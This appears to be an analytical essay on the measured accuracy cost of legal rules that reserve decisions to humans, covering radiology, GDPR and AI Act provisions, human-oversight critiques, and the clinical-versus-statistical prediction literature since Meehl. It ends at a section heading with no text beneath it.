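# The Measured Cost of Reserving Decisions for Humans Where Algorithms Decide Better

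## The argument from measured cost and the terms it uses

Mandated human decision authority is a legal or institutional rule under which a person, not an algorithm, must make a given decision or be able to change it. Medicine, aviation, insurance, hiring and the courts all have such rules. An algorithm here means any fixed procedure that turns information about a case into a prediction or a decision, from a short formula to a large neural network. The rule does little harm unless the algorithm decides better than the person, in which case it can lead to missed diagnoses or avoidable crimes. Researchers in several fields have measured some of this harm, and their measurements bear on whether the law should keep reserving decisions for people in order to preserve human agency, meaning people's own power to decide.

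Radiology is a clear example. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared professional radiologists reading chest X-rays with an AI system whose predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of them. Yet in American hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, a person still signs the report. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires "the radiologist or other practitioner who performs radiology services" to sign reports of their own interpretations. The rule dates from 1986 and does not mention software.

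Some hospital managers say that such rules hold them back. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospital system, said in early 2026 that the system was prepared to start replacing radiologists with AI in some circumstances once regulation allowed, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. European law already allows a little of this. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara received certification for software that reports some mammograms as normal without a radiologist looking at them, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). Vara stresses that the software replaces the radiologist for those scans, whereas most earlier products only gave a second opinion.

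### Grades of human authority

Rules that reserve decisions to people reserve different amounts. It helps to separate four grades.

- **Sole decision.** A person decides, and no algorithm's output may enter into it. A law that barred judges from seeing a defendant's computed risk score would have this form.
- **Final say after advice.** The algorithm recommends, and a person then decides. Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, gives the example of a doctor who must make the final diagnosis even though an AI system summarized all the evidence.
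- **Veto.** The algorithm's decision takes effect unless a person stops or changes it.
- **Review on appeal.** The algorithm's decision takes effect, and a person reconsiders it only if someone affected asks.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and the courts. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the article requires that a human be able to override the system, which is more than being present, but it does not require a human to approve each output. Similarly, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a company cannot remove its system from the high-risk class by adding a person who has no real power to overturn the result.

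The line between a final say and a veto is sharper than it looks. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person with the final say to a gate, since no decision comes out until that person acts, and the person with a veto to a switch, since the process runs on by default and the person can only redirect it. A mandatory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it has become. (They also describe people who set limits for a system beforehand and revise them as they see how it behaves. No single decision passes through those people's hands, so theirs is a different sort of control from the four grades above.)

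The accuracy of decisions, though, depends less on the legal grade than on how often people depart from the algorithm and how often they are right when they do. A radiologist who signs whatever the software proposes holds a stronger legal position than a supervisor with a veto, but doesn't change any decisions. The grade matters more for time and labor, because a gate requires someone's attention in every case.

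Law can also push toward automation. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that law regularly affects whether people stay in a decision process or leave it. In aviation, for example, rules described in Lobel's *Automation Rights* (2024) allow aircraft to fly as little as a thousand feet above one another if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying.

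### Three arrangements and the cost of a rule

What a rule costs depends on what people would do without it, so a measurement has to compare whole arrangements. Three matter most. In the first, the *human alone* decides without the algorithm. The *algorithm alone* decides without a person. The *assisted human* sees the algorithm's output and then decides. A rule requires one of these and forbids at least one other, and its cost is the gap between them:

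cost of the rule = value of the best arrangement it forbids − value of the arrangement it requires

If the result is zero or negative, the rule costs nothing, since a sensible institution would have chosen the required arrangement anyway.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that each arrangement handles the same 100 X-rays, and count the correct diagnoses.

| | Human alone | Algorithm alone | Assisted human | Cost of requiring a human final say | Cost of banning the algorithm |
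|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 80 | 90 | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| Hospital 2 | 80 | 90 | 94 | none | 14 |

In both hospitals, the algorithm gets ten more cases right than the unaided radiologist. In Hospital 1, requiring a radiologist to have the final say results in five fewer correct diagnoses in every hundred. In Hospital 2, the same rule results in no loss, because the radiologists there add something to what the software detects. Finding that an algorithm outperforms unaided people is therefore not enough to show that giving humans the final say does harm; researchers also have to measure how well people decide with the algorithm's help.

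*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses *augmentation* to mean that the assisted human beats the human alone, and *synergy* to mean that the assisted human beats both the human alone and the algorithm alone. Hospital 1 has augmentation without synergy, since the assisted doctors' 85 is above the unassisted doctors' 80 but below the algorithm's 90. Two people could easily think they disagree about this hospital if one said "AI helps doctors" and the other said "Doctors hold AI back", although both claims are true.

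Which comparison to use depends on the question. As Vaccaro and colleagues note, augmentation is a sensible measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. A hospital that must employ a radiologist for every scan can use it to judge whether the software is worth buying. A legislature deciding whether to keep that requirement must also consider how the algorithm performs alone, because measuring augmentation takes the requirement for granted.

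The gap between the algorithm alone and the assisted human will come up often enough to need a name. An *override* is a final decision by a person that differs from what the algorithm would have decided, and the *override loss* is how much worse the assisted human does than the algorithm alone. It is negative when overrides help. For yes-or-no decisions there is a simple formula. Say that a person overrides a share *o* of all cases and is right in a share *q* of those overrides. Each correct override repairs an error and each mistaken one creates an error, so

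override loss = *o*(1 − *q*) − *oq* = *o*(1 − 2*q*)

In Hospital 1 the radiologists might override the software in 15 cases out of 100 and be right in 5 of them. They would then correct five errors and introduce ten, lowering the score from 90 to 85. The loss disappears once half of the overrides are right. A radiologist who is less accurate than the software overall can therefore still improve on it by choosing the right cases to dispute.

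The formula gives every error the same weight, but in medicine some errors do more harm than others. Agarwal and colleagues' model gives separate weights to a false alarm and a missed disease. Under this model, a radiologist should report disease whenever the odds that it is present exceed the weight of a false alarm divided by the weight of a miss. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the radiologist should report disease when its probability is above about 9%. Two radiologists with equal accuracy can therefore do very different amounts of good, depending on which errors they make.

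The "best arrangement" that a rule forbids may be a mixture of human and algorithmic decisions. *Case allocation* means sending some cases to the algorithm and others to a person by criteria fixed beforehand. Vara's software, for example, clears plainly normal mammograms and leaves the rest to radiologists. A requirement that a person sign every report forbids this mixture as well as full automation. If the mixture would do better than either the algorithm or a person alone, a comparison with the algorithm alone understates the cost of the requirement.

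### The six premises

The argument from measured cost uses comparisons like these to support a recommendation about rules. It also depends on a distinction between two kinds of value. The *instrumental value* of agency is the value of the better results that a person's deciding brings about. The *intrinsic value* of agency is the worth that a person's deciding has in itself, whatever the results. Comparing the three arrangements captures some of the instrumental value. For example, if radiologists catch the software's mistakes, the assisted human scores higher and the rule's measured cost is lower. The comparison leaves out intrinsic value and any benefit that the researchers did not measure.

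The argument has six premises.

1. On some decisions, algorithms outperform people.
2. Giving a person the final say loses part of that advantage.
3. The loss is a welfare loss of significant size: it leaves people worse off in ways that matter, such as their health, safety or money.
4. The people who make the rule can know at that time that the algorithm is superior.
5. Decisions reserved for the sake of agency are relevantly like the decisions that researchers have studied.
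6. The agency that the rule preserves is not worth the loss.

Conclusion: legislatures and institutions should lift such rules.

All six have to hold for the same decision. Evidence that a formula predicts better than judges, combined with evidence that radiologists misuse good software, does not show that judges would misuse a good formula. The argument could succeed for reading mammograms and fail for sentencing, in which case it would only count against reserving mammogram reading for humans.

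Lifting a rule is also a fairly modest demand, since a hospital freed from the signature requirement could still keep its radiologists. Lobel goes much further and asks for a right to demand AI and a duty to deploy it where it outperforms people, and in certain circumstances a legal ban on human intervention. Lobel complains that lawmakers look at the failings of machines in absolute terms and seldom compare them with those of the people who now decide. Lobel wants the comparison to cover much more than performance, including who can explain a decision, how easily anyone can trace a failure, and who is liable for it. The six premises rest mostly on performance, so a defender of human authority could accept every number and still appeal to one of these other considerations.

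Green (2021) also distrusts human oversight but draws a different lesson. Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm, show empirical support for its proposed form of human oversight, and win public approval for both before it starts, so that neither the algorithm nor a human final say is accepted by default.

Each premise has opponents. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called Katz's idea of replacing radiologists unrealistic, so he would probably reject premise 1 for radiology. But that dispute is partly about jobs, and the premise is about decisions. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* points out that radiologists spend only a minority of their time on diagnosis. Software could therefore read scans better than they do without being able to do the rest of their work.

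Defenders of AI as an assistant reject premise 2. They argue, as Agarwal and colleagues summarize it, that a radiologist can correct the software's mistakes and may know things about the patient that the software does not. Facts that the person has and the algorithm lacks are called *private information*. In a hospital, they might include the patient's laboratory results or the treating doctor's reason for ordering the scan.

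Someone could accept both of those premises and still reject premise 3 by arguing that accuracy in a study doesn't measure anyone's welfare. In the X-ray experiment, "accuracy" means agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced radiologists, and a diagnosis that differs from theirs may not change what happens to the patient.

Lawyers who want to know why a device works before they rely on it would resist premise 4. Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) argues that even where a device statistically outperforms humans, a court can usually find a duty to use or follow it only if users have enough further information to judge how likely it is to cause harm. That argument is about negligence, and permitting a hospital to use a device takes less proof than blaming the hospital for not using it. But the worry also applies to permission, because a lawmaker cannot tell from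 a good average record on past patients how the device will do on next year's.

The opponents of premise 5 are legal scholars who hold that due process requires a responsible person to give reasons in words that the affected person can follow. In their view, a ruling on bail or custody is at least partly a *value-laden decision*, one that depends on which aims to pursue or how to weigh them as well as on what will happen, and a study of forecasting would miss the judgment about aims.

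Anyone who places a high enough intrinsic value on agency will reject premise 6, regardless of the other five premises. The idea that agency has intrinsic value is old in philosophy, psychology and economics, and Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method for measuring how much people value the right to decide beyond the benefits it brings them. A lawmaker needs some rate of exchange to weigh agency against a loss in lives or money, and comparisons of accuracy don't provide one.

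## What the law reserves to people and the reasons given

Whether a loss of accuracy counts against a rule that reserves decisions for people depends on why lawmakers made the rule. If they expected people to catch software's mistakes, evidence that people add more mistakes than they catch removes that reason, but if they acted out of respect for the person affected, the evidence only shows how much accuracy is lost. Most such rules have several reasons, as five from the United States and Europe show.

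### Five rules

The oldest of these rules covers mammograms. The US Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 and the regulations under it require a qualified physician to interpret each examination. To qualify, a doctor needs, among other things, at least 60 hours of education in mammography and 240 examinations read under supervision. To stay qualified, the doctor must read 960 examinations every two years. The written report must name the physician who read the examination. Software may mark suspicious spots, but an American clinic could not let it clear mammograms without a physician. Vara's European certification does allow its software to do so.

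Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. A refused loan can qualify. The article makes exceptions where such a decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where the person explicitly consents, or where another law authorizes it. A company that relies on a contract or on consent can let an algorithm decide alone, but it must provide human intervention if the person asks for it, and let them express a view and contest the result.

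Article 22 has applied since 2018 but may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Member states agreed their position on the wider package of changes in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come. The original article therefore remained law.

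Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, mainly requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the article also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check where it would be disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

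None of these duties applies yet. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set later dates. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses, which include biometric identification, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The delay took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

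California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide medical necessity, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The forbidden acts do not include approval, so the law guards against wrongful refusals much more than against wasteful payments.

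Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. Under the act, licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork and to draft treatment plans, as long as they review and approve the plans. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. Companies may offer AI therapy to the public only if a licensed professional conducts it.

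### Which reasons accuracy data can refute

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in an automated process can fill. Some have little to do with performance. The person may be there to give reasons, take the blame, slow the process down or keep a job. For the five rules, the reasons that matter most are accuracy, accountability, contestability (the affected person's ability to challenge a decision), dignity and agency. The table sorts the rules by what their texts emphasize.

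| Rule | Main reasons | If people's overrides make decisions worse |
|---|---|---|
| US mammography rule | Accuracy | The main reason fails |
| California SB 1120 | Accuracy for the individual patient, accountability | The accuracy reason fails, if the insurer's software aims at medical need |
| Illinois therapy act | Safe and competent care, accountability | The case for approving treatment plans weakens |
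| AI Act, Article 14 | Accuracy, protection of fundamental rights | Part of the reason fails |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Contestability, dignity | Most of the reason survives |

Evidence could undermine the mammography rule more easily than the others, because the training hours and numbers of examinations it requires are all proxies for skill at reading mammograms. If software reads them better, and physicians with the final say make its readings worse, skill no longer justifies the rule. In 1992 Congress was comparing well-trained readers with badly trained ones, and software of this kind was not an option.

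The two-person check on biometric matches is also about accuracy, but it reduces false matches while increasing missed ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each checker confirms 90% of true matches and wrongly confirms 20% of false ones. If the checkers err independently, together they confirm 4% of the false matches and 81% of the true ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to stop an innocent person than to miss a suspect. If both checkers fall for the same misleading resemblance, the second adds less protection than in this example.

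SB 1120 rests partly on the argument from private information, that a doctor may know things about a patient that the software does not. It forbids insurers' software to rely solely on data about groups of patients and directs the doctor to the individual record. Evidence that doctors' overrides lower accuracy would count against that argument. But an insurer saves money by refusing care, so it may prefer software that refuses too much, and a study of software built to predict medical need would not show that an insurer's version is safe. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals often defend their jobs by arguing that they catch errors, which hides the alternative of demanding better software. The association's sponsorship is therefore some reason to check the claim about errors, though it doesn't make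 the claim false.

Sometimes the claim is plainly true. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues recount that an audit found 93% of those findings were wrong, and that 44% were still wrong when a person had reviewed the case. Cancelling accusations at random would not have lowered the error rate, so the reviewers either could tell true accusations from false ones or had easier cases.

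Accountability means that an identifiable person answers for a decision. A licensing board can discipline a doctor but not a program, however accurate the program is. This reason for reserving decisions to people fails when the person who answers had no control over the result. Crootof and colleagues call someone in that position a *liability sponge*. One of their examples involves the USS *John McCain*, a US Navy destroyer whose steering system let crew members transfer control of the ship without realizing it. The ship collided with another vessel in 2017, and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such failures are often out of the human's control and that the law should assign responsibility without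 making scapegoats.

It is hard to contest a decision that nobody can explain. A person can explain a decision, but someone who merely passes on a score may be inventing the explanation afterwards. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people considered decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. The source of the data affected their answers far more, so a company might gain more legitimacy by changing what data it collects than by adding a human reviewer.

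The argument from dignity has a strong and a weak version. The strong version holds that letting a machine make an important decision about someone treats that person as an object, however good the decision is. Evidence of accuracy cannot refute this. The weak version holds that a human matters because a human can listen, take account of unusual circumstances and respond to a challenge. Researchers can test this version because it is partly a claim about what reviewers do. Crootof and colleagues think the importance of dignity depends on the kind of decision. In their view, it has no bearing on whether a person or a machine should aim at an incoming missile, but it might justify keeping judges in charge of sentencing even if software predicted reoffending better.

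Agency is the hardest of the five reasons to find in the texts, and no operative provision gives it as a purpose. The closest mention is in a recital, or introductory passage, of the AI Act. It lists "human agency and oversight" among the principles for trustworthy AI and explains it in terms of personal autonomy, dignity and human control. But a loan applicant's autonomy is different from a bank employee's control over the software, and a rule can protect one without the other.

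### Oversight policies and their critics

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found two faults. The policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, but the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot, because they defer to bad advice, reject good advice, and do both in biased ways. The policies also make questionable algorithms easier to adopt, because an agency can answer criticism of a tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and can blame that official when the tool fails.

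The override formula shows how damaging the first fault would be. If a reviewer cannot tell the software's right answers from its wrong ones, the reviewer's overrides are in effect random, and the share that are correct equals the software's error rate. If the software errs in 10 cases out of 100 and the reviewer overrides 10 at random, the reviewer fixes about one error and creates about nine. Random overrides help only when the software is wrong more than half the time, and an agency should not be using such software at all.

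The second fault Green identifies is visible in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, at sentencing. It called the score one tool among others, said judges could reject parts of it, and required written warnings about its limits. Crootof and colleagues note that Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača later tested such warnings in an experiment and found limited effects. The court's confidence in judges' discretion had helped make the tool acceptable, but the safeguard turned out to be weak.

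European law creates a similar temptation because Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company that adds a person may therefore take its decisions outside the article. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that affected people may then learn very little about what the added person does. They compare the label "human in the loop" with the environmental claims that companies use to make their products look clean.

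Green's argument and the argument from measured cost both rest on the premise that people oversee algorithms badly. Green worries about flawed tools that officials fail to stop, whereas the measured cost comes from officials making the results of good tools worse. Solove and Matsumi (2024) accept the same evidence and are even warier of automation. They hold that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and that humans often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. On their view, adding a human reviewer does not fix the problem when a decision should not have been given to software.

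Crootof and colleagues agree that humans in the loop are often ineffective, but they put much of the blame on lawmakers who never decided what the human was for. They want lawmakers to name the role, because it determines what powers the person needs. Someone who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, while someone who is there to explain the decision only needs to see how the system reached it. American railroad regulations show that law can be this specific. Designers of automatic train control must limit how much information an operator has to process, give warning before the operator has to act, and explain what the automation has done and why.

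Naming the human's task is a good answer to the charge that oversight rules are vague, but a weaker one to Green's evidence about ability, since it doesn't make anyone good at the task. It does make failure detectable. If a rule's declared purpose is to correct errors, the rule has to be repealed if the corrections make things worse. Lawmakers who foresee that may prefer to declare a purpose that no study can refute. Crootof and colleagues suggest fines or a presumption of bad faith for companies that misdescribe the human's role, but a legislature that did the same would face neither.

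The law professor Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. He considers accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and effects on third parties, and finds that none of them supports such a right. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he concludes that people should instead have a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

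Huq is also skeptical of individual appeals. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines that most objections to a grading system come from wealthy parents whose children rightly received low grades. If fallible human reviewers give in to some of these objections, the total number of errors rises. An appeal process reviews only the decisions that people have the means and motive to dispute, which are not a random sample. Huq would therefore review the tool's overall performance instead.

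That would improve accuracy, but a student with a wrong grade would still have nobody to talk to. Some defenders of human judges also argue that in a democracy, those who judge should be open to being judged in the same way, and good calibration doesn't answer that argument. Huq's conclusion leaves room for it, because a right to a human decision could exist in particular settings, such as sentencing, even if there is no general one.

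### Telling authority from a signature

All of these reasons except job protection require the person to do something. Crootof and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only reply that the computer won't allow it. People can blame the clerk, but the software has made the decision. Someone who signs off on a decision can also contribute nothing to it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine procedures.

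In their joint guidelines on Article 22, European regulators say that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The person responsible must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts also look at what happens in practice. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the referring court, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the bank's formal final say made little difference. The same year an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber's human review was little more than symbolic when the company deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud.

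A regulator can therefore ask how long reviewers spend on a case, what information they see, whether they need a manager's permission to disagree with the software, and how often they disagree. The disagreement rate is the easiest of these to collect but also to misread. A reviewer who never disagrees may not be checking the cases, or may be checking them carefully and using software that is nearly always right.

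Judging reviewers by how often they override the software can make decisions worse. In the hypothetical Hospital 1, ideal radiologists would override the software only for its ten errors. The hospital's radiologists override it 15 times and reduce accuracy, but they look more independent, so an institution that fears being accused of rubber-stamping has a reason to prefer them. Regulators could remove that incentive by planting known errors among the cases and checking whether reviewers find them.

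## Clinical judgment compared with statistical formulas since 1954

Since the 1920s, long before AI, researchers have scored the predictions of professionals and simple formulas against known answers. Their results are the oldest evidence for premise 1, that algorithms outperform people on some decisions. In this literature, *clinical judgment* means combining information about a case in one's head, in any profession, so a parole board exercises it as much as a doctor does. *Actuarial* or *mechanical prediction* means combining the information by a fixed procedure, such as adding up points or looking up a rate in a table.

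### How the comparison works

Researchers pick a group of cases and an outcome they can check later, such as whether people released on parole break its terms. A professional studies each case and makes a prediction. A formula makes a prediction from some or all of the same facts, and the researchers count how often each was right. Both have to predict every case, because a professional who could skip the hard ones would look better for that reason alone.

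Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the method to a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess listed 21 facts about each person, such as age and number of previous offenses, and counted the ones that experts considered favorable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

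In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared counselors' predictions of college students' first-year grades with those of a formula that used only the students' high school record and one aptitude test. The counselors saw both of these, along with other tests and an eight-page form about the student's life, and then interviewed the student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

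Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, drew on about 20 studies comparing professionals' predictions with those of statistical formulas for his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the professionals in all but one, and that exception rested on a statistical error. The largest gap came from a 1941 study by Wittman of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, which sorted patients into five grades of improvement. Based on Grove and Meehl's figures, a 30-item scale predicted the right grade for about 81% of the 343 patients, while the hospital's psychiatrists did so for about 45%. Predicting "unimproved" for every patient would have been right 41% of the time. The psychiatrists' score may be too high, since the hospital's own staff judged how well each treatment had worked.

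### What the pooled studies found

Meehl's book alarmed many clinicians, and some of them set out to refute it. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behavior, on subjects from cancer recovery to business failure. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinical judgment was substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. The professionals' experience made no consistent difference, and they did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview.

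In Grove and Meehl's earlier summary, a study "substantially" favored one side only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By this standard, 64 studies favored the formula, 8 favored the professional, and 64 were ties. The professional had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. The eight studies that favored the professional had no field or profession in common. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where professionals do better, but concluded that chance and the professionals' extra information probably explained the eight results.

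In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 67 studies from 56 years of research, all on predictions by mental health practitioners. In the most rigorous studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. The advantage varied with what the practitioners were predicting, the setting and how much information they had.

Hiring and admissions are closer to the decisions that laws now regulate. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. It measured accuracy by correlation, which is 0 if predictions are useless and 1 if they line up perfectly with the outcome.

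| Outcome predicted | Formula | Professional judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College or graduate grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success, such as finishing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formula's correlation is more than 50% higher than the experts'. Kuncel and colleagues calculate that an employer who hires three in ten applicants, and has experts judge the files instead of using a formula, loses about a quarter of the selection process's contribution to the rate of good hires. The experts knew the jobs and the organizations well, and often had facts that the formula did not use.

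These correlations may slightly overstate how well the formulas predict, because a formula with weights chosen to fit one group of applicants usually does worse on the next. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this. Under their strictest correction, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but did not reverse for any. The estimate for other academic success is based on professional judgments of only 161 students.

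The best evidence for clinical judgment comes from medicine. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) pooled 12 studies that compared doctors with scoring systems during a patient's first day in intensive care. The doctors were better at telling who would die. Their odds ratio, which compares how often a method predicts death for patients who die with how often it does so for survivors, was 1.92 times that of the scores. Neither method was accurate enough to be of much use in treatment decisions. A plausible explanation for the doctors' advantage is that they can see things at the bedside that a score built from a fixed list of measurements leaves out. Simple diagnostic rules have also seldom beaten doctors outright. Often the rule misses fewer sick patients but raises more false alarms, or the reverse, and which is better depends on how much harm each error does.

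### Why formulas do well

A formula's main advantage over human judgment is that it gives the same answer to the same facts. An admissions officer may count test scores heavily for one applicant and lightly for the next without a good reason, and this inconsistency adds random error, or noise.

A framework called the *lens model*, which Kuncel and colleagues use, separates noise from bad weights. If a person has no insight beyond the facts in the file, then

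person's accuracy = *R* × *G* × *S*

where *R* is the accuracy of the best formula, *G* is how closely the person's usual way of weighing the facts agrees with that formula, and *S* is how consistently the person sticks to it. All three are correlations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test and a work sample are uncorrelated with each other and correlate with later job performance at 0.4 and 0.2. The best formula gives the test twice as much weight and reaches an accuracy of 0.45. A formula that weights both equally reaches 0.42. A manager who also weights them equally on average, but with a consistency of only 0.8, reaches 0.34. The manager's inconsistency lowers accuracy by about 0.08, compared with about 0.02 for the equal weights.

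The psychologist Robyn Dawes found the same robustness in real data. Formulas with equal or even random weights predicted well as long as each fact counted in the right direction. Careful weighting still helps somewhat, and fitted weights did better than plain sums in the 136 pooled studies. But an institution that lacks the data to fit a formula can add up the few facts that matter and expect to lose little accuracy.

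The example also explains an odd finding by Lewis Goldberg. In 1970 he built formulas to imitate the ratings of 29 clinicians who had used a personality test to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Each formula diagnosed the patients more accurately than the clinician it imitated, because it copied the clinician's weights, including the mistakes, but left out the noise. The gain was small, but Grove and Meehl report that it has recurred in 15 studies.

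Inconsistency would be harmless if people departed from their usual weights for good reasons. The manager in the example could match the copied formula if those departures had a correlation of about 0.16 with the part of performance that the two facts don't explain. Kuncel and colleagues report that lens model research has typically found correlations at or very close to zero.

Formulas also have the advantage of feedback. Statisticians fit a formula to outcomes, whereas a parole board may never learn what happened to most of the people it released, and never learns what those it kept in prison would have done. Giving people feedback helps them less than one might expect. In a 1965 study, also by Goldberg, judges learned immediately whether each diagnosis was right, over 861 trials, and still did much worse than a formula that gave several test scores equal weight.

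### Gathering facts and combining them

Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people collect information effectively but are less good at combining it into a decision. The electroshock scale is an example. Many of its 30 items were psychiatrists' own impressions of the patient, some as speculative as whether the patient had an "oral" or an "anal" character. The sum of the items still predicted more accurately than the staff who supplied those impressions.

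The Apgar score for newborns requires a trained person to make the observations but not to add them up. A nurse or doctor observes the baby's heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and color, rates each from 0 to 2, and adds the ratings.

A clinician learns something from an hour's interview but may give a vivid impression far more weight than it deserves. The usual remedy is to have the interviewer rate a few specific qualities and then weight the ratings with a formula. Many rules that reserve a decision for a professional don't separate gathering information from combining it. California's law on insurers, for example, requires a doctor both to consider the individual patient's history, which is partly gathering information, and to make the decision, which is combining it. The evidence supports the first requirement much better than the second.

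### The broken leg

Meehl's book contains the best-known argument for letting people overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night, but the researcher then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so following it would be absurd.

Such facts matter even though each is rare, because there are many kinds and together they could affect a sizable share of cases. Grove and Meehl accept this and call for more research on it, but deny that it justifies what professionals usually do.

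The argument applies the override formula in reverse. If most of a professional's departures from the statistical formula were correct, the professional would score higher than the formula. Professionals usually score the same or lower, so it cannot be true that most of their departures are correct.

Grove and Meehl themselves point out a gap in the argument, which is that many disagreements with the formula are noise and don't involve special facts. Suppose a clinician departs from the formula in 20 cases out of 100. In 4 of these the clinician has noticed something like a broken leg, and is right in 3. The other 16 result from inconsistent weighting, and the clinician is right in 6. The clinician is therefore right in 9 of the 20 cases and wrong in 11, which is 2 fewer correct than the formula. A clinician who used the formula and overruled it only for the 4 special facts would get 2 more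 cases right than the formula alone. The worst arrangement would be to tell the clinician to ignore special facts but keep judging by eye, which would get 4 fewer cases right than the formula.

At 84%, the odds that the professor will go to the movies are a little over 5 to 1, so a new fact should reverse the prediction only if it is more than five times as common among similar people who stay home as among those who go. A hip cast easily meets that threshold. Looking tired might be twice as common among those who stay home, which would lower the chance to about 72% and leave the prediction unchanged.

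Few of the facts that parole boards or admissions committees rely on are as easy to verify and interpret as the cast on a broken leg. A prisoner's apparent remorse, for example, is hard to observe reliably and has an uncertain connection to future crime. People also misjudge how well their own exceptions turn out, because they remember the times they saw something the formula would have missed and tend to forget the times what they saw didn't matter. Grove and Meehl therefore recommend that professionals set a high threshold for overruling a formula, though in 1996 they knew of no study that tested how well this works.

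### Managers who overruled a hiring test

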